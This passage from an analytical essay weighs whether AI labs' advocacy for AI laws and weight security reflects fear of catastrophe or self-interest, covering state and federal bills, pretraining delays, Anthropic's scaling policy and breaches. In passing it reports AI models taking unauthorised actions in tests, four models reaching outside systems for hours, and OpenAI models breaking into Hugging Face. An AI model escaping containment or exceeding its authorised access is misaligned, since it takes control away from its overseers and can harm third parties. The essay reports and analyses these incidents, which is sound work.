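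The law behind the code applies even to companies that don't sign it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in every quarter of a year, 3% would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. A fine that large could lead even a selfish lab to spend more on security.

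Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised other parts, including the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any of it, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. Meta could also have signed only the safety and security chapter, so its dislike of the copyright rules can't fully explain its refusal. But Meta remained subject to the Act, and it may have refused because it wanted to choose its own way of complying.

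Signing is only moderate evidence that the companies were concerned about theft, because they would have had the same duty if they had refused. Signing also gave them a clearer way to satisfy the Commission.

### The Massachusetts dispute

The clearest split between OpenAI and Anthropic came in Massachusetts. In July 2026 the state Senate voted to require leading labs to undergo independent reviews of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The labs would have to publish the findings, but the state couldn't use them to halt development, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. The rules would apply only to labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue and would carry fines of up to $3 million, the Chinese financial site 中财网 (2026) reported.

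Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart. OpenAI also argued that the reviews would slow the release of models that help defenders against hackers. As Ryan describes the provision, the state can't hold back a model until a review is finished, which weakens this objection. Any delay would have to come from the lab's work to support the reviewers or its response to their findings.

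Google also opposed the proposal, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The trade associations CCIA and SIIA (2026) called a related audit requirement premature because the state hadn't established whether qualified auditors existed or what standards they would apply. A lab could share that worry and still want strict security. Anthropic itself had asked in June for standards for evaluators.

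The labs disagreed here about how often outsiders should test models, not about protecting weights, so OpenAI's opposition is evidence of how much outside scrutiny it will accept and only indirect evidence of how much it fears theft.

The proposal may never become law. The Senate put it into an economic development bill that the House had passed 148 to 2 without any rules for frontier AI. By early December the two chambers were still negotiating, and the bill will lapse if they don't agree by 5 January, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).

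### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written and shown to a few congressional offices. Readers can compare it with the framework Anthropic had published in June.

In the June framework, Amodei proposed strict security rules for developers, who would have to secure their whole development environment, publish an outline of their security programme and give a government agency the details on request. Anthropic also suggested a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to labs, so that labs couldn't choose the most lenient one, The Decoder reported. It thought Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

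The October draft kept the security duties. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered them better than those in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. But Anthropic's draft was weaker on enforcement. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the lab could also pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

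To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Badly protected weights would not be enough unless the government could also show that such a disaster was imminent. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

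Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft had taken its thresholds from California law and that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". He promised to rewrite the clauses that overrode state laws and said he was open to discussing the others. Mowshowitz, who quoted the reply in full in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), thought Anthropic had put its business interests first. He argued that the government must be able to stop a dangerous model immediately and argue about it in court later, because some mistakes can't be undone.

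Anthropic had a particular reason to distrust that arrangement, since the government had used almost the same approach against Fable 5 in June. The draft would have bound Anthropic on security while making it harder for officials to shut down its products. A company might write such a bill because it sincerely feared both theft and the Trump administration, or because it wanted credit for strict rules that rarely hurt it.

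Anthropic had not meant the public to see the draft, so it is better evidence than the June framework of what the company would settle for. Amodei's stronger proposal, that the law should also consider whether a model's security had kept pace, came in November, after the criticism.

### The federal bills of December 2026

Three bills to regulate frontier AI were before Congress by 4 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

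- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluators and set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

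These bills are mainly about testing and approval, but a regulator could use a licence or a safety standard to require labs to secure their model weights. The SAFE AI Act would be a good test of whether labs accept binding rules, because it combines enforceable standards with the kind of liability OpenAI tried to avoid in Illinois. A lab that objected only to the liability could say so and support the rest. Two of the three proposals appeared that week, too recently for the labs to have a record on them.

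Labs also give up less by supporting an audit requirement than they did a year ago. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, so a law requiring auditors would add little to what the labs must already do.

### The record compared

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024, vetoed) | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
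| SB 53, California (2025) | Endorsed | Asked for other agreements to count as compliance | Unclear | Unclear before passage |
| EU code, safety and security chapter (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Criticised an early version, welcomed the final one | Welcomed the final version | Unclear | Unclear |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Backed | Backed | Unclear | Unclear |
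| Senate proposal, Massachusetts (2026) | Backed | Opposed | Opposed | Unclear |
| Federal rules (2026, before December) | Drafted its own bill, strong on security and weak on blocking | Proposed its own framework, vague on who it covers | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI opposed a state law in 2024 and backed a much milder one in 2026. Anthropic took the stricter side whenever the two labs disagreed about a state bill, though it also tried to soften SB 1047 and criticised the stricter version of RAISE.

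A lab's support for a binding rule is weaker evidence of its motives than its opposition, because a selfish lab may also support a rule that burdens its rivals more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of labs motivated by fear and 50% of selfish labs would support a particular rule. If both motives were equally likely beforehand, a lab's support would raise the probability that it is motivated by fear from 50% to 64%, and its opposition would lower that probability to 17%.

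The 50% figure depends on which developers are exempt. SB 53, the final RAISE Act and the Massachusetts proposal all exempt developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's support for them is therefore somewhat better evidence of concern than support for a rule without an exemption would be.

OpenAI's record is evidence that its concern about catastrophe wasn't strong enough to outweigh its dislike of liability and frequent outside tests. The record is only weak evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted to keep model weights secure, because it signed the EU code, which has the largest penalties of any of these measures.

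### Money spent on lobbying and elections

OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each spent about $3 million while asking for different rules, so the totals are weak evidence of either company's motives.

Labs and their leaders funded opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The group's first target was Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Meta set up its own political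 groups to back state candidates friendly to the AI industry, and had committed about $65 million to those groups by early 2026.

Anthropic also paid for a poll of 1,264 Massachusetts voters, which found broad support for state safety rules. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) was scheduled for release on 20 July, four days before the Senate passed its proposal.

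Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action is better evidence that it accepted binding rules than its endorsement of SB 53, because the donation was expensive and supported rules that would bind the company. But Public First Action also favours limits on chip exports to China, which would help Anthropic commercially, and it campaigns on AI rules in general rather than weight security. Brockman's donations are weaker evidence about OpenAI, since a company doesn't control how its president spends his own money, but they did go towards defeating the author of a law that OpenAI had welcomed.

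## Whether the labs' own security matched their advocacy

How a lab protects its own weights is more direct evidence of how much it fears theft than its donations to political groups. In 2026 Anthropic postponed training and moved engineers to security work. But it has also loosened some of its promises, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders see things they meant to keep private.

### The delayed training run

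Anthropic told investors in its S-1, filed on 26 October 2026, that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model to protect its weights better (summarised in Radar Digital, *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training*, 2026). In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge body of text. On 30 November Amodei announced a delay to the company's next model (Ortutay, Associated Press). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his passage.

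| | S-1, 26 October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than a month | At least six weeks |
| Dates | Not given | From November to January |
| Model | A new frontier model, unnamed | The next model, unnamed |
| Purpose | Protecting the weights and intellectual property | "Primarily" better weight security and better alignment |

These are probably two descriptions of one delay, though neither Anthropic nor Amodei confirmed this in these passages. The lengths are consistent, since six weeks is more than a month, and a company about to sell shares would have had good reason to tell investors that its next model would be late. It would also be a surprising coincidence if Anthropic had two delays of similar length for much the same reason. However, Anthropic filed the S-1 before the training run was due to start, and it is not reported to have mentioned alignment in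 the filing. Until Anthropic clarifies this, it is safer to count the two descriptions as one sacrifice.

Fear of theft was therefore a main reason for the delay but not the only one. Amodei said that no security incident or credible suspicion of one had led to the decision.

The delay could still have made commercial sense. A delay pays for itself if it lowers the probability of theft by more than the cost of the delay divided by the cost of a theft. With made-up figures of $1 billion for the delay and $20 billion for the theft, the probability would have to fall by more than 5 percentage points. If the theft would cost $100 billion, about a tenth of Anthropic's July valuation, it would have to fall by more than 1 point.

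The delay was also a smaller sacrifice than it looks. According to Rojas, Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Chips that aren't pretraining a model can serve customers instead, and Anthropic has been short of chips. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* quotes an employee explaining that Anthropic tightened its usage limits at busy hours in spring 2026 to cope with demand.

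Ortutay reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. The stock had been trading for less than two weeks and a single day's rise could have had many causes, but it gives no sign that shareholders regarded the delay as a serious loss. They could hardly have prevented it anyway, because a special share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, according to its S-1.

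Amodei's best argument that the delay was costly is that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a lead. A lab that loses its lead may lose customers for much longer than that. However, outsiders can't check the original schedule, and a company whose training run was late for technical reasons could say it had delayed the run for security. If Anthropic did this in its prospectus, it took a legal risk.

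Anthropic's decision in January will be better evidence. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security. A second postponement, after competitors had released new models, would be harder to explain as publicity or convenience. But Anthropic will judge its own progress, so starting on schedule won't prove that its security is good enough.

In the same essay, Amodei described other delays, which were meant to stop customers from misusing a model and the model from misbehaving, not to prevent theft. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. It lost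 sales and research time as a result of these steps.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to research better ones. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei presented this as a first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of more than 60 days. Anthropic may be waiting less because it fears losing its lead, since a lab with that fear would want its competitors to wait as long as it did. But it has so far committed to less than a quarter of the wait that Amodei recommends.

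### Engineers moved to security work

About 150 of Anthropic's product engineers moved to its security, reliability and privacy teams in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Some pretraining researchers also took on security work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its usual work.

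Anthropic announced all this in a blog post about changes it had made after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. But *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the moves began in April, and Anthropic didn't disclose the incidents until July. Unless it knew about the incidents much earlier, they can explain only the later moves. In April, Anthropic also announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability alarmed the company, and outsiders gained access to the model. In March, the company had exposed internal files. Any of these events could have prompted the first moves.

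Commercial interest would easily justify a reassignment of this size. If each engineer costs $1 million a year (another made-up figure), 150 of them cost $150 million. That is about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and well below the $532 million that a selfish lab would have spent on security in the earlier example. Customers also benefit directly from better reliability and privacy.

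A later reassignment is somewhat better evidence. Rojas reports that by November Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees out of pretraining, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and inference (running finished models). It was now moving more than 100 others from these teams. The teams improve Anthropic's models, so losing staff may slow its next model and not just its next feature. But the employees went to alignment, monitoring and misuse safeguards as well as security, and Amodei didn't say how many would protect weights.

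Anthropic also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to Nolan. This helps contain a misbehaving model and makes theft harder, because a thief has to move terabytes of weights out of the cluster. Anthropic had used the size of the weights as a defence since May 2025, when it began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. At a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, for example, a thief would need 20 days to copy a two-terabyte model, which would give the security team time to notice.

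Both leading labs paused some training after the July incidents. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and followed its models' break-in at Hugging Face, while Anthropic stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. These pauses are weak evidence of what either lab would do without an embarrassment, and they were responses to escaped models rather than theft. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

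### The narrowed ASL-3 promise

Anthropic had made a different choice 18 months earlier, when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards that each level of model ability requires. The revision excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. Anthropic then put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time with the release of Opus 4.

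Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research pointed out that this exclusion was broad. Anthropic counted insiders as sophisticated if they had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request more access to them. A large share of a lab's technical staff may fit that description. These insiders are also the best placed to steal a model, and RAND's SL3 is meant to stop disloyal employees.

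The revision seems somewhat at odds with Anthropic's 2023 call for every lab to adopt a two-person rule. Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to weights, so it did follow the rule to some extent. It may therefore have had fairly good protection against its own staff but been unwilling to promise that the protection would work.

The timing makes the change more informative than an ordinary revision, because under the old standard Anthropic would have had to delay Opus 4 if it judged that it couldn't meet it. It lowered the standard instead. A lab that feared theft above everything else would have waited, though Anthropic did at least change the text publicly rather than break its promise silently.

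By November 2026 Anthropic was willing to wait. Its models had become more dangerous, which fits the fear explanation, but they had also become much more valuable. Radar Digital gives Anthropic's revenue as about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A company that earns nearly 14 times as much has more to lose from a theft and can more easily bear a delay, so the change in Anthropic's behaviour doesn't show which of the two motives was behind it.

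### Staff at the cloud companies

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking even the narrower form of its security commitment. ASL-3 was supposed to protect the weights against corporate spies. Habryka reasoned that this included spies at companies such as Amazon and Google, which own the data centres where Anthropic runs Claude. Their staff can physically reach the machines, and he doubted that Anthropic could stop spies among them from stealing the weights.

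Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections wherever it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions, but said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. His reply addresses whether Anthropic had exempted the cloud companies, which would have been a plain breach, but not whether the protections would stop a determined engineer at one of them, which outsiders have no way to test.

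The chip encryption that OpenAI proposed in 2024 would reduce this danger. Until such technology is mature, a lab that rents its computers has to trust the company it rents them from.

If Habryka was right, his point counts against the trade-secret explanation as much as against fear. Google competes with Anthropic, so a company that cared only about its intellectual property should also want to keep its weights off Google's machines. Anthropic accepted the risk because it needed chips and customers. A lab with either motive might do the same, so the dispute is better evidence of the limits of Anthropic's security than of its reasons for wanting it.

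### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards, which was a stronger commitment than any single security standard. Anthropic also promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before it trained models that reached ASL-3. It later dropped that promise and did not explicitly list the removal in the policy's main version history.

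On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the binding pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as a set of more flexible responses. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also had a practical argument about security. RAND had concluded that no lab could reach SL5 alone, so a promise to pause until Anthropic reached that level might have meant pausing until the government helped.

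Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, notes that Anthropic calls these goals nonbinding and that it had raised $30 billion in the same month. In the roadmap, Anthropic says it aims to complete "a strong majority" of the important security improvements on its list. A lab could miss a few crucial improvements and still meet that goal.

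Critics disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* says the main change is that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models, at least when a competitor has released one first. But before the revision, a contributor to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had argued that the policy never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic had misled people in how it presented the policy.

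In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz worried most about the practical consequences. He thought Anthropic had abandoned the preparations that would make a pause physically possible, and feared it would no longer even consider one. Anthropic delayed pretraining nine months later, so this fear was at least partly wrong.

The delay is stronger evidence of motive because by November Anthropic no longer had a published rule requiring it. A company that pauses under such a rule may do so to avoid the embarrassment of breaking it. But without a binding promise, nobody can count on Anthropic to delay again if its leaders come under pressure or change their minds.

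Amodei viewed the whole record more favorably, writing in the November essay that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed only in part. He thought the company sometimes made sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes didn't, and at other times acted because circumstances left it no choice. His view fits the contrast between May 2025 and November 2026.

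### Breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic

A lab often can't control whether it is breached, though it can control whether it keeps its promises. It has to protect every system and every employee's account, while an attacker needs only one weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of labs that fear catastrophe and 70% of selfish labs suffer a publicly known breach within three years. A breach would then lower the probability that a lab fears catastrophe from 50% only to 46%.

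Failures that a lab could easily have avoided, or that it hid, are stronger evidence about its motives. If 30% of frightened labs and 60% of selfish ones would hide a breach, learning that a lab hid one lowers the probability that it was frightened from 50% to 33%.

OpenAI did not tell the public about a security breach for more than a year. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its AI technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but didn't inform the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers and seemed to be a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

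OpenAI signed the White House commitments on protecting weights three months after telling its staff about the intrusion. A lab that wanted all labs to be safe could have told the others, at least privately, how the intrusion happened. Staying silent protected OpenAI's reputation, though the company may also have thought that publicity would attract more hackers. Because the hacker stole ideas and not weights, the episode is better evidence of how OpenAI treated trade secrets than of how it treated dangerous models.

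Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave a more serious account in June 2024. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo calling the company's security badly inadequate against foreign spies, and that he had shared it with board members after a major security incident. He said OpenAI reprimanded him for this and, when it fired him that spring, made clear that the memo was a major reason. OpenAI had also accused him of leaking because he had shared a document with outside researchers. He described the document as a harmless brainstorming paper from which he had removed anything sensitive.

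OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with his description of its security. It also said it had dealt with the 2023 intrusion and told its board about it before he joined. No court has examined the dispute, and each side had a reputation to defend.

If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI punished an employee for an argument very close to one it published weeks later, in its six proposals of May 2024 for protecting AI infrastructure. Punishing him would be hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of theft, or even with a sensible concern for trade secrets. It would make more sense if executives mainly wanted to control what the board and the public heard. The dismissal has no bearing on OpenAI's motives if the company's own account is correct.

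Anthropic's known failures in 2026 look more like carelessness. In March, a mistake in the settings of its publishing system exposed unpublished files, including a draft announcement of Mythos. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* attributes this to human error. At the end of the month, the company accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither mistake exposed model weights, but both were easy to prevent. A company that spends heavily to stop advanced attackers should also catch such errors.

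The unauthorised use of Mythos was more worrying. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for the public and gave about 40 organisations access to it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that an outside group reached the model on the day of the announcement, through a contractor's access to another company's systems. The group could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut it off. Even so, sharing a dangerous model with defenders creates more points of access to secure.

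Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that four of its models had reached outside computer systems during security tests, after someone wrongly left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Radar Digital, the unauthorised sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A lab that takes that long to stop its own model might also be slow to notice someone stealing its model weights, although the tests ran in an environment set up with an outside partner, not where Anthropic keeps its weights.

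### Outside ratings

Outside groups have graded the labs repeatedly, but mostly on general safety. In 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored how well companies manage risk, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded them twice.

| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2025 | AI Safety Index, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ |
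| Google DeepMind | 20% | C− | C |
| Meta | 22% | D | D |
| xAI | 18% | D | D |

Anthropic, which campaigned most for security, came first each time, so its advocacy at least doesn't conceal an unusually poor record. But its lead over OpenAI was small, and the graders thought no company did well. SaferAI had already lowered Anthropic's grade in 2024, from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, because Anthropic's revised policy replaced measurable commitments with vaguer ones. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the grade fell again to 1.7 in October 2025.

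These graders relied largely on what companies publish, which puts firms that say little at a disadvantage. Google's defences, for example, could be better than its grades suggest, because it rebuilt much of its internal security after Chinese hackers broke into its network in 2009. But those defences did not stop the thefts by Ding, an insider.

The direct estimates of security against theft are rougher. They rose from between SL2 and SL3 in 2024 to about SL3 in 2026, which suggests modest progress, but different people made the two estimates using different methods. Neither estimate supports a detailed ranking of the labs.

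Outside evaluators may make it possible to measure labs' security better. Johnson reports that Anthropic has let several, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, work inside the company with access like that of employees. If a lab let such a team try to steal its weights and publish the security level it found, the public could compare the lab's defences with its advocacy. A lab that only wanted to look secure would have little reason to agree to such a test.
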